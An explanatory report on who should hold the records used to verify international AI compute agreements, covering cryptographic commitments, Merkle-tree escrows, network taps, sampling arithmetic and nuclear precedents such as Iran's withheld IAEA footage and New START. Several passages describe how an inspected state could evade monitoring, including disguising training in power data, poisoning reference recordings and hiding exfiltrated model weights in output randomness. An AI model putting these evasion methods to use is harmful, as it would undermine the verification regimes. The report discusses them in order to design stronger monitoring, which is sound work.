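# International Custody of AI Compute Monitoring Data and Split-Key Access

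## Compute monitoring records and the choice of who holds them

Compute monitoring data are records of where AI chips are and what they have been used for. AI chips are specialized processors, housed by the thousand in data centers. They are used mainly for training, which builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers (its weights), and inference, which runs the finished model for users. "Compute" means the processing power they supply. Many proposals for international limits on AI begin with compute because chips are physical objects that outsiders can count, and because, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board noted in *Verification of Frontier AI*, a single company makes about 90% of the most advanced ones.

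Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will carry out an AI training run above a certain size. Scher and Thiergart (2024) use roughly this case as their test in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Neither government will accept the other's word, so each must show the other what its chips did. The state whose chips are monitored is the inspected state, and the state that wants proof is the verifying state (technical papers call them the prover and the verifier). In a two-way treaty, each government has both roles, so it must grant the other any access it demands for itself.

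No such regime exists as of December 2026. The US and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). After a further meeting in Shenzhen, the US Treasury Secretary said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither report mentions a limit on training or a way to verify one. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six separate approaches to verification and warn that many of the technologies still need to be built and tested. Any assessment of a custody arrangement therefore has to rely on engineering designs and experience with older treaties, mostly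 nuclear ones.

### Four classes of record

A chip inventory records how many chips a state has, who owns them and which buildings they are in. It proves little about how the chips are used, but the other records depend on it. A state cannot show that all its chips were used within the rules until the other side knows how many there are. Inspectors can compile an inventory by visiting sites and counting chips. Chips could also report their own location, for example by exchanging signals with servers at known places and timing the replies. Scher and Thiergart note that this method might reveal only a chip's general location.

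Exact locations would matter to the inspected state because a rival's planners would want them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the research group Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify facilities holding only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, and intelligence services presumably know more than a public catalog contains. Even so, satellites may miss facilities that draw less than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and a complete inventory would include those facilities. Data centers are already military targets. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Nuclear negotiators have faced the same difficulty. Philippe, Glaser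 and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, attribute North Korea's reluctance to declare its sites to a fear of supplying a "target list" for a preventive attack.

Power and utilization readings show how heavily chips are being used and roughly what for. Some are chip telemetry, which a chip or its server reports about itself, and others come from a meter that the verifying state installs. During training, chips alternate about once a second between computing at high power and exchanging results at lower power, and a meter can detect this cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on the supply to a whole facility. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them. When the operator used the best disguise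 they found, a day of monitoring still detected at least 87% of runs. Because the meter detects a repeating cycle, other loads with a similar cycle can also set it off.

A rival could learn from the same readings when a large training run began and ended, and how much capacity is idle and could be redirected in a crisis. The readings expose more when the instrument records in finer detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one chip, took ten million readings a second, and distinguished training from both inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also cite earlier attacks that used physical signals to recover a model's structure and weights, or to reconstruct users' text. A facility meter that samples about ten times a second should reveal far less, which is a good reason for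 a treaty to specify the sampling rate as well as the instrument.

A workload log is a record of what a cluster of chips computed and when. It is probably the strongest evidence of the four because it lets the verifying state compare the logged work with the chips' total available time. A site with 10,000 chips running for 30 days has 7.2 million chip-hours. If checked logs account for 7 million of those hours, and the smallest forbidden training run would need 1 million, the remaining 200,000 are too few for one. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The verifying state would test the logs by having a sample of the work rerun on hardware that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart admit is "a tall order".

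Rerunning a job requires its code, its data and usually the model itself, so workload logs are also the most commercially revealing records. They can expose model weights, training methods, and who the customers are and what they asked. Baker and colleagues say stored training data and prompts might contain, for example, individuals' medical data or states' classified intelligence. If a government uses a commercial AI service, the company's logs would include records of some of that government's own activities.

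Inspection records are the notes, measurements, seal numbers, photographs and camera footage that come from visits and continuous watching. They show that the declared chips exist, that nobody has moved them and that the monitoring equipment is intact. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report adds that inspectors might also audit a site's security, which would produce a list of its weak points. Footage is sensitive because it shows the layout of the building, the guards' routine and which technicians handle the machines, and a foreign intelligence service could use it to choose which technicians to try to recruit. The volume of records could be large. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear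 sites and collects over a million pieces of encrypted data from more than 1,400 cameras and 400 other sensors.

Some of these records stay sensitive longer than others. A months-old utilization reading is of little use to an attacker, but a data center's coordinates remain useful for as long as the building stands. The UN Scientific Advisory Board identifies location and computing capacity as the basic facts where transparency and security conflict most sharply.

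### Hashes, commitments, signatures and encryption

A state that handed over every record in readable form, or plaintext, would settle most questions about its compliance but also reveal everything just described. Four cryptographic tools allow a state to hand over less.

A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string, often 256 bits. The same file always produces the same string, and even a small change to the file produces a different one. With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly find two different files that produce the same string, or recover a file from its string if the file's contents are hard to guess.

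That condition matters for treaty records, many of which are short and easy to guess. Suppose a state hashes the number of chips in a building and its rival knows the number is below 100,000. The rival can hash every candidate in a moment and see which one matches. A commitment closes this gap by adding a long random number, called a salt, before hashing. If *m* is the record, *r* the salt and *H* the hash function, the state publishes

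*c* = *H*(*r*, *m*)

and keeps *r* and *m* to itself. With a 256-bit salt, guessing would take on the order of 2²⁵⁶ attempts. When the state later discloses *r* and *m*, anyone can recompute *c* and confirm that the record is the original one. In the scheme that Philippe and colleagues designed for North Korea, the inspectors supply a second random number, which proves that the state made its commitment after receiving that number. Rivals may also distrust each other's hash functions. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) answers this by combining the American SHA family with the Russian GOST family, so that neither side depends on a single standard. None of this makes a record true: a state can commit to a false inventory as easily as to an honest one.

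A digital signature shows who issued a record and whether the record has changed since it was signed. The signer uses a private key to produce a tag, which anyone with the matching public key can check. The signature is reliable only while the private key stays secret. Scher and Thiergart warn that an attacker who extracted a chip's key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

Encryption scrambles a record so that only someone with the right key can read it. Unlike a hash, an encrypted file still contains the whole record, so a rival who copies it today can read it if they later obtain the key. Designers can reduce that risk by splitting the key among several holders.

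### What "custody" covers

Custody of monitoring records involves four decisions: who stores a copy, who can read it, who decides when someone may read it, and what may leave the store afterwards. A treaty can settle each of these differently. Cankaya gives an unusually clear example in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working draft from June 2026.

In this design, network taps sit on the cables that carry traffic in and out of the inspected state's AI servers. When a user sends a prompt and the model answers, the tap hashes the traffic and sends out only the hashes, over an optical fiber that splits so that both governments receive the same stream. The inspected state keeps the original traffic. At any later date, the verifying state can challenge a sample of hashes, and the inspected state must feed the matching plaintext into an evaluation room,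 an isolated computing facility on its own territory. Each government has its own trusted computer there. Both computers check the plaintext against the hashes, rerun the declared computation and test the result against the treaty's rules.

| Question | Answer in Cankaya's design |
|---|---|
| Who stores a copy? | The inspected state stores the plaintext; both states store the hashes |
| Who can read it? | The inspected state, and the computers inside the evaluation room |
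| Who decides on access? | The verifying state chooses which hashes to challenge |
| What may leave? | A verdict in a format agreed beforehand, once both governments' computers concur |

The verifying state therefore decides which records are examined, although it stores no plaintext and its officials read none. Moving an encrypted copy to a vault in a third country would change the answer to the storage question but could leave the other three answers the same. Cankaya rejects even that step and keeps confidential data inside the monitored facility, whether encrypted or not. A proposal for "neutral custody" is hard to assess until its author has answered all four questions.

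### Leaks, and records that change or disappear

The inspected state fears that its records will leak. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which the verifying government and its domestic companies work together to steal model weights, code and training data. Records could also leak without a foreign custodian. Baker and colleagues note that an AI company creates a risk just by storing prompts, and that doing so may conflict with data protection law or with what customers want. Some companies let customers choose to have no data retained.

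The verifying state, by contrast, worries that someone will alter, withhold or destroy the records before it can use them. Chip telemetry is especially vulnerable because software under the operator's control reads it. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an operator could invent readings, or replay old readings from a permitted job while running a hidden one.

Altered records can also weaken monitoring without setting off an alarm. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a monitor that compares a chip's current with earlier reference recordings of permitted work. With unaltered recordings, the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training. Kimpson then added 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold. The monitor then detected none of one kind of hidden training, and it raised no extra alarms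 on permitted work that might have warned the verifying state. Someone could achieve the same result by editing the stored reference later, so reference recordings need as much protection as the readings compared with them.

Missing records are harder to interpret. In Cankaya's design, an inspected state fails the challenge outright if it cannot produce the plaintext behind a hash. Otherwise, a cheater could delete the evidence without penalty. But a disk failure or a missile strike on a data center can also destroy records. Cankaya sees the same difficulty with records that don't match. If the verifying state treats every technical fault as a violation, false accusations will wreck the agreement, but if it readily accepts faults as an excuse, deterrence weakens. The draft calls for an agreed procedure to distinguish error from malice but leaves the details open.

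Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, try to use a single device to prevent the inspected state from hiding significant information in the monitored traffic and the verifying state from extracting proprietary information from the device. Hashes largely satisfy both conditions, but the inspected state must still store all the hashed data for as long as the agreement requires.

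Proposals differ on how long the records should be kept. Baker and colleagues suggest that a short period, perhaps days, would limit the exposure of sensitive data, especially when checks find no discrepancy. Cankaya wants the verifying state to be able to re-examine old records with better software, so that a cheater has to anticipate detection methods that do not exist yet. Cost is a minor factor, since Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data costs around 0.01% as much as processing it. Keeping records longer allows more time to discover a violation but leaves more data for thieves to steal. Holding commitments abroad does not remove this tradeoff, because they can be used to detect an altered record but not to restore a deleted one.

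## Records kept by the inspected state, with commitments held abroad

The simplest custody arrangement is national custody, in which the inspected state stores all the plaintext records on its own territory and the verifying state holds only commitments. A thief who broke into the verifying state's archive would find random-looking strings. Two governments could set this up without creating an international institution, and in a two-way treaty neither would have to give its companies' secrets to the other. The drawback is that the verifying state depends on the inspected state to preserve the records and produce them when asked.

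### Capturing traffic inside the data center

Commitments are more credible when the inspected state does not make them itself. In Cankaya's design, network taps generate the commitments, so the inspected state cannot write a false log at the end of the day and commit to that instead. The taps run continuously and process all traffic the same way.

Prompts, answers, file transfers and technicians' remote logins all pass through a tap. The tap hashes this traffic in batches of packets (the small chunks that networks divide data into), without detecting where one message ends and the next begins. It adds no timestamp, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry a hidden message. Each government makes its own record of when the hash arrives.

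The verifying state relies on the tap, so the inspected state must assume that the tap is hostile. The splitter that gives both governments the same hashes is two fused glass fibers, which each side can examine under a microscope. The inspected state hashes its own copy of the traffic and compares the results with the hashes it receives. If they match, the tap has sent only hashes.

A hostile tap could still signal through the timing of its light pulses or some other property of the light. To block this, the inspected state adds a relay that converts the light to an electrical signal and back, and re-sends the hashes on its own schedule. The verifying state has reason to distrust this relay, so it uses another splitter to check that the hashes leaving the relay are the ones its tap produced.

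The inspected state might also try to smuggle out the results of hidden work in the technical fields attached to each packet. Some of these fields must be unpredictable to keep connections secure, so the two governments cannot fix them in advance. In the scheme by Cankaya and colleagues, the governments choose the values together. Each commits to a random number, both then disclose their numbers, and a device writes the combination into the packets. Because each side commits before seeing the other's number, neither can steer the result.

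The inspected state need not store every byte of the plaintext if it keeps enough information to regenerate it exactly. It also writes a manifest that links the hashes to the work they came from. Without the manifest, it could not find the right plaintext when the verifying state challenged a hash, because each hash covers a batch of packets and batches cut across messages. Suppose that each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token (a word or part of a word), and the model gives two answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the remaining 40 tokens fall under the next hash.

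Cankaya suggests two versions of the manifest. The private one contains the details that the evaluation room will check. The optional public one gives the verifying state only broad labels, such as that one range of hashes covers an answer to a prompt and the next covers a file download. The verifying state can use these labels to choose what to challenge, and it need not trust them because the evaluation room tests them too.

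If each hash covers a fixed number of packets, anyone who counts the hashes learns roughly how much traffic the site handles and when it is busy, even without seeing the traffic itself. The inspected state could hide this by adding dummy traffic, but it would then have to store and explain that traffic like the rest.

Storing the records is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the needs of a site with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. If the site wraps every token in its own 200-byte message, a year of output comes to about 1,260 petabytes, which would fit on roughly €22.5 million worth of hard drives, under 1% of the cost of such a data center. The verifying state would need up to 200 petabytes for the hashes if the tap hashed every packet separately, and 2 petabytes if it hashed them a hundred at a time. Larger batches save storage but take more computing to check,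 because the evaluation room has to redo all the work in a batch to check its hash. With one hash a month, it would have to redo a month of computing.

### Whether encrypted copies should stay at home

Cankaya bans confidential data from leaving the facility, even encrypted, because the two sides can accept different amounts of leakage. A slow hidden channel out of the inspected state's servers does little harm, because it could not carry the results of a large computation. But the verifying state's computers in the evaluation room handle model weights and customers' data, and Cankaya thinks that even a few bits leaking from the room to the verifying state could matter. Although a few bits of a model's weights are worthless to a thief, a few bits about customers can reveal, for example, whether a certain ministry uses the service.

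This is a good reason to guard the evaluation room but a weaker one to ban encrypted exports, because someone without the key can learn little from a well-encrypted file beyond its size. The better argument for the ban is that nobody can recall a copy once it is abroad, so the inspected state has to trust that the key will stay secret and the cipher unbroken for as long as the contents are sensitive. If the archive stays in the inspected state, a foreign intelligence service must first break into a guarded building, which it could try under any arrangement.

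Banning plaintext from leaving a site also has a drawback, because every monitored data center then needs its own evaluation room. Cankaya acknowledges that more rooms mean more places where a leak can happen, and mentions sending data over a secure link to fewer, shared rooms instead. A room might need only three server racks, so a state with a handful of very large sites could probably guard one at each. For a state with dozens of sites, a few shared rooms on its own territory look safer, and the data would leave each site encrypted but stay in the country.

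In a later note, Cankaya calls this version of the draft outdated because it underestimated how soon zero-knowledge proofs would be practical. Such a proof lets one party convince another that a statement about some data is true without disclosing the data. If these proofs become efficient enough, the verifying state's computers would never have to process the plaintext, and the inspected state would have even less reason to let a copy go abroad.

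### An escrow for declarations

Network taps cannot produce some records, such as a list of a state's data centers. The state has to write that list itself, and it may want to disclose it gradually as it gains confidence in the other side. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) proposed that nuclear states commit to their inventories long before they are willing to publish them. The states could later open selected entries and prove the history of individual warheads. Philippe and colleagues developed the idea into a full escrow for North Korea.

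A state could hash its whole declaration at once, but then it would have to disclose everything in order to prove anything. The escrow avoids this with a Merkle tree, a structure in which hashes are combined in pairs. Take four sites with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄. The state hashes the first two together and the last two together, then hashes those results to get a single value called the root:

root = *H*(*H*(*h*₁, *h*₂), *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄))

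The state publishes only the root. To prove later that the fourth site's record is unchanged, it discloses that record along with *h*₃ and *H*(*h*₁, *h*₂). Anyone can then recompute the root and check it against the published one. The other three records stay hidden, and the state cannot substitute a new record for the fourth without changing the root. Each extra level doubles the number of records a tree can hold and adds only one hash to the proof.

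For North Korea, Philippe and colleagues laid a grid with lines one minute of arc apart over a rectangle of 6 degrees of latitude by 7 degrees of longitude. This gives 7 × 6 × 60² = 151,200 points, each standing for an area of about one square mile. They wrote each point's two grid coordinates as nine-digit binary numbers and joined them into an 18-bit path through the tree. Each digit determines whether the path turns left or right, so it runs from the root and ends at the leaf that holds the entry for that location. A proof takes 18 hashes, or 576 bytes.

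Experts expect North Korea to have only 100 to 200 relevant sites, so nearly all the leaves in the grid would commit to the statement that nothing is there. These empty leaves let the state prove that it has no site at a given location by opening only the leaf for that location. With an ordinary list, it would have to open the whole list to show that the site was not on it.

Each entry contains a secret salt and the inspectors' random number. Its outer layer gives the type of facility, its coordinates and its status, plus a hash of an inner layer that lists the warheads, missiles and nuclear material at the site. North Korea could open the outer layer when it agreed to discuss a site and the inner one just before inspectors arrived.

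The inner layer needs its own salt, because its hash becomes visible once the outer layer is open.

Philippe and colleagues also describe how to update the escrow. For each new period, the state signs a commitment that includes a hash of the previous one. To rewrite an old declaration, the state would have to change every later commitment, and the other side already holds copies of them.

### A year of workload logs

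The same structure works for compute. Suppose a state divides its chips into 1,000 groups of 100 and logs what each group did every hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so the log has 8.76 million entries. Ten bits can number the groups and fourteen can number the hours, so each entry has a fixed 24-bit path in a tree of depth 24. A proof for one entry consists of 24 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 768 bytes. Because every group has a place for every hour, the state cannot omit an hour unnoticed and must enter something, even if only that the chips were idle.

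The inspected state should publish a root of its log every hour and chain the roots together. A single root published in December would be of little use, because the state could rewrite the log until then. A year of hourly roots comes to about 280 kilobytes, so the verifying state could store them all on almost any device.

Every entry needs its own salt. A utilization figure in whole percent has only 101 possible values, and each proof includes the hash of the neighboring leaf. Without salts, the verifying state could hash each possible value until one matched, and so read an entry that the inspected state had never opened. Groups with identical entries would also have identical hashes, so an observer could see which groups were doing the same thing without guessing any values.

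Network taps have a version of this problem. Cankaya and colleagues point out that if each hash covers one token in a predictable wrapper, the verifying state can read every answer using a table of only about 200,000 hashes, one for each token in the model's vocabulary. They estimate that a specialized chip running for a month could recover meaningful text of up to about seven tokens. They recommend at least ten tokens per message, or one hash for every hundred packets. Including unpredictable details in the hash, such as the time of a response, would also block the attack.

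The inspected state must also keep the salt for each log entry, about 280 megabytes for the year. If it loses the salts, it can no longer prove anything about the log, even if the plaintext is intact.

Nobody would check all 8.76 million entries. The verifying state picks some at random after the inspected state has committed to them, and the inspected state supplies the proof and the plaintext for those. If a fraction *p* of the entries is false and the verifying state checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false entry is

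1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 0.1% of entries are false, 3,000 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. This chance hardly changes with the total size of the log, so Cankaya can apply the same arithmetic to fleets of any size. It depends heavily on the share of entries that are false, as the following cases show for the log of 8.76 million entries.

| Hidden activity | False entries | Chance that 3,000 checks find one | Checks needed for 95% |
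|---|---|---|---|
| 10 groups for one day | 240 | 8% | about 109,000 |
| One group for a whole year | 8,760 | 95% | about 3,000 |
| 100 groups for ten days | 24,000 | over 99.9% | about 1,100 |

Negotiators therefore have to decide how small a violation they want to catch before they set the number of checks. In the earlier example of compute accounting, the smallest forbidden training run took 1 million chip-hours. With 100 chips to a group, that run would make 10,000 entries false, and 3,000 checks would have about a 97% chance of catching it. The checks take comparatively little computing. If rerunning an entry takes as much computing as the original work, 3,000 checks use 300,000 chip-hours, which about 34 chips could supply over the year.

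These figures assume that a check always exposes a false entry. The Merkle proof shows only that the entry is the one the state committed to, so the rerun has to show whether it is true. If reruns caught only half of all false entries, the 95% would drop to 78%. Honest logs can also produce mismatches. If faults spoil 0.1% of the entries in an honest log, 3,000 checks will turn up about three mismatches, as many as for a cheater with the same share of false entries. A commenter on the forum version of Cankaya's draft warned that a cheater could hide within the normal rate of false alarms until the verifying state learned to ignore mismatches.

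### Sites and traffic that no commitment covers

A commitment fixes what a state declared but doesn't reveal what it left out. The tree in the example has a place for every hour of 1,000 groups, but none for a 1,001st group in an undeclared building. Another commenter raised this objection with Cankaya, who agreed that finding hidden data centers is an important problem and said the design is not meant to solve it.

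Philippe and colleagues deal with omissions by combining the escrow with inspections. If the United States suspects activity at some location, it gives North Korea the coordinates, and North Korea must show the contents of the matching leaf. If the leaf lists a site, the two sides can schedule an inspection for later. If the leaf is empty, inspectors visit the location. A state that expects such requests has good reason to declare everything at the start. An AI treaty could use the same procedure with a map of data centers, although each request would reveal some of what the other side's satellites and spies had noticed. The procedure also depends on someone first suspecting a location.

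Independent records of chip production would help inspectors detect missing chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips, very probably has a list of the permanent identifiers it burns into them. Cankaya, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, urges the company to put the list in a Merkle tree and publish a new root each time it adds a batch. The list would stay private until TSMC disclosed it to cleared inspectors, who could compare it with the identifiers of the chips in declared data centers and work out how many were missing. Publishing the roots early would prevent later claims that a government had pressed TSMC to alter the list during a dispute. The list would not show where the missing chips went, and chips from other factories, including China's own, would need separate records.

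Hidden work can also leave a declared site inside traffic that the taps have properly hashed. An AI model's answers are partly random and reruns do not always reproduce them exactly, so an operator can encode a message in the small differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could still be hidden this way. At a site with 200,000 chips running at full output, this adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to carry out a one-terabyte model in under three days while every hash still matches its plaintext. More exact reruns would shrink this channel, and Cankaya and colleagues report that some widely used software can already reproduce a model's answers exactly when the hardware and settings stay the same. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* centers on measuring the channel. The verifying state checks how well a permitted computation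 predicts a randomly chosen output, and the part it fails to predict gives an upper limit on how much hidden information could have left.

### Iran's camera recordings, 2021–2022

A state can also commit to complete and truthful records and then lose them or refuse to hand them over. Iran's dispute with the IAEA over camera footage is the closest real case. It involved no cryptographic commitments, but Iran kept the recordings and decided when anyone could see them.

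Under the 2015 nuclear deal (JCPOA), the IAEA had installed more monitoring equipment in Iran than Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement required. Some of the cameras watched workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. According to Business Recorder, footage at various locations had stayed under seal in Iran since February 2021, and the IAEA could not view it. Iran still let inspectors service the equipment every three months (IAEA, 2022). According to Crisis Group, Iran's envoy to the IAEA said the agency would get the memory cards only when Iran resumed implementing the JCPOA.

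Iran stored the recordings, and nobody could view them until Iran allowed it. The seals protected the footage against secret editing but gave the IAEA no way to get it.

The arrangement failed first at Karaj, where an incident in June 2021 damaged the cameras at a centrifuge workshop. Iran let inspectors see the four cameras on September 4. BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported that the inspectors found one destroyed, another badly damaged and two apparently intact. The destroyed camera's storage medium and recording unit were missing from the remains. IAEA head Rafael Grossi later said the agency doubted whether the footage could simply have vanished.

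Inspectors use the term "continuity of knowledge" for an unbroken record that lets them rule out changes between visits. The IAEA lost that continuity at Iran's Karaj workshop. Iran allowed replacement cameras there in December 2021, but the IAEA could not rule out that the workshop had operated before then. It concluded that it could no longer recover full continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuges. It has no recording that would show how many centrifuges, if any, Iran made during the gap.

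Even the recordings that survived were of little use to the IAEA while Iran withheld them. Iran moved the Karaj equipment to Natanz and set up another workshop at Esfahan, where it let the IAEA install cameras. Crisis Group reported that without access to the recordings, the agency could not confirm whether the Esfahan workshop had begun making centrifuge parts.

Iran ended the arrangement in June 2022, when it decided to remove the 27 cameras that the IAEA had installed under the JCPOA. It left in place about 40 cameras covered by its safeguards agreement, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022) reported that Iran would also remove the devices tracking enrichment at Natanz. On June 9 inspectors took down the cameras at a research center in Tehran and two workshops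 at Esfahan, and stored the cameras and their data there under IAEA seal (Murphy, 2022, for Reuters). Grossi warned that in three to four weeks the gap in monitoring would deal a "fatal blow" to efforts to revive the deal, according to the Arms Control Association.

If the cameras had sent commitments (hashes of their footage) to the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna, the agency would have known which hours of footage existed and when each camera stopped. It could also have detected any later edit without relying on a seal. But the hashes could not have restored the missing recording from Karaj or made Iran hand over the rest.

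If a state loses its chip inventory, inspectors can count the chips again, and they can rerun a lost workload if its inputs, model and settings survive. They can't recreate camera footage or power readings, so a treaty that leaves these records with the inspected state should at least require a second copy in another building. A duplicate stored elsewhere might have survived the incident at Karaj.

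Extra copies do not stop a state from refusing a request, so the treaty has to say in advance how long a state has to answer and what follows if it does not. In Iran's case the warning period was a matter of weeks, and it would be shorter for compute. A site with 10,000 chips could finish the 1-million-chip-hour training run from the earlier example in 100 hours, so a forbidden run could be complete just over four days after the site's hashes stopped arriving.

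## Records sent to the rival state: chip telemetry and treaty data exchange

If the inspected state sends its records to the verifying state as it produces them, it can no longer lose, alter or withhold what it has already sent. But the government it fears most then holds a readable copy. The United States may soon require exported AI chips to report their location, which would send data in one direction only. Under New START, a nuclear arms treaty, the United States and Russia sent each other data for twelve years.

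### What an exported chip would report

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, is meant to stop smugglers from taking restricted AI chips to China. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several ways to verify where a chip is. An auditor could visit the customer, or a US company that controls the chips could certify that it still has them all. The chips could also answer "pings" from a trusted server at a known place, which is the only one of these methods that produces telemetry.

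In a typical design, the server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its private key and sends it back. The server times the round trip. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometers away. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip was still in the neighboring Malaysian state of Johor. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem nearer unless someone has extracted its key.

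This is enough for export control, and it gives away little beyond the chip's general location.

Under the bill, most of this information would go to companies. The version that the House Rules Committee (2025) posted that August would have the Commerce Department require a location mechanism before export. Companies with export licenses would also have to notify the department if they had credible information that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it. The seller would receive the location pings, and the US government would mainly receive reports of suspected diversion or tampering. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that pings protect privacy without enabling government surveillance. That argument may reassure a customer in an allied country, but Chinese officials are less likely to accept it because US authorities can compel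 an American company to hand over its records.

Health telemetry reveals more than a chip's location. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, optional monitoring software for data center operators. A program on the operator's servers reads each chip's power draw, utilization, temperature, errors and software settings, and sends them to a dashboard that Nvidia hosts. The operator can also see where its machines are. Nvidia says the software can read data but cannot control a chip. Because the software is optional, a smuggler can leave it out. Customers who do install it give Nvidia readings that can show when a training run starts and how much capacity is idle. These readings would be unnecessary for a treaty that required only location data.

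No US law yet requires exported chips to report their location. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill to require this on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In July its supporters expected the Senate to include it in its annual defense bill. On December 3 Congress was still considering a location requirement, and the head of one advocacy group estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

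The industry questions whether the requirement is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could implement chip tracking, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this.

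### China's summons of Nvidia

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in its H20, a chip designed for sale in China under US export limits. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and American experts' claims that Nvidia's location and remote-shutdown technology was mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. The next week, in a longer statement headed "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.", it argued that hidden controls would help hackers.

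The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, points out in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that disables a chip outside a permitted area.

The summons is imperfect evidence of how China would respond to telemetry under a treaty. Washington had just decided to let Nvidia resume H20 sales, and Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so the regulator had a commercial reason to raise doubts. China was also offered nothing in return for being tracked. Still, a bill that had not passed was enough to provoke a public accusation, and the regulator treated location reporting and remote shutdown as parts of one problem. That is understandable, because both functions would run in code written by the American seller, and a buyer who cannot inspect all of that code has no good way to confirm that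 it reports location without also allowing remote shutdown. The network taps in Cankaya's design avoid this problem because the inspected state can check everything that leaves them.

### How New START moved data

New START took effect in February 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Each government compiled a database of its missiles, launchers, bombers and warheads, including their bases and the identifying numbers of individual missiles and bombers. The United States sent its first database to Russia that March, according to RIA Novosti's *Russia, US begin data exchange under New START* (2011), and the two governments then exchanged updates every six months.

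Between updates they sent notifications, for example when a missile moved to another base. The messages went between two Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, round-the-clock communication offices that Washington and Moscow had agreed to set up in 1987. The American center is part of the State Department and the Russian one is part of the Ministry of Defense. No third party handled the messages or kept a copy.

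New START also covered missile telemetry, the readings that a missile radios to its engineers during a test flight. Each year the two sides exchanged recordings from an equal number of launches, up to five, and each side chose which of its own launches to share. The earlier START I treaty had required both sides to broadcast telemetry from nearly all test flights unencrypted. New START could require less because telemetry was not needed to verify any of its limits. A compute treaty could not let states choose which training runs to share, because a state that had broken the limit would withhold the run that broke it.

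Under Article VII of the treaty, each government could publish data about its own forces but needed the other's agreement to publish data it had received, apart from overall totals. Neither could publish coordinates, identifying numbers or site diagrams unless both agreed. The United States did publish data about its own forces. Kristensen (2018), in *New Data Shows Detail About Final Phase of US New START Treaty*, used a full unclassified American data set to work out which submarine launch tubes the navy had deactivated, and noted that no comparable Russian data was available.

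The rule restricted publication but not use, so Russian intelligence analysts and targeting staff could read the American database, and both governments must have assumed that they would. Both could accept this partly because each had long photographed the other's missile silos from space and kept some of its own warheads on submarines at sea, whose positions the treaty did not require it to disclose.

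The United States and Russia exchanged data steadily under New START. They had sent 19,852 notifications by spring 2020, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*, and 23,609 by April 7, 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War*. That is nearly six a day since 2011. They sent about 3,750 of these in the last two years of that period, when the pandemic had stopped inspections. They kept exchanging databases even in the days after Russia invaded Ukraine, while Russian nuclear forces were on heightened alert.

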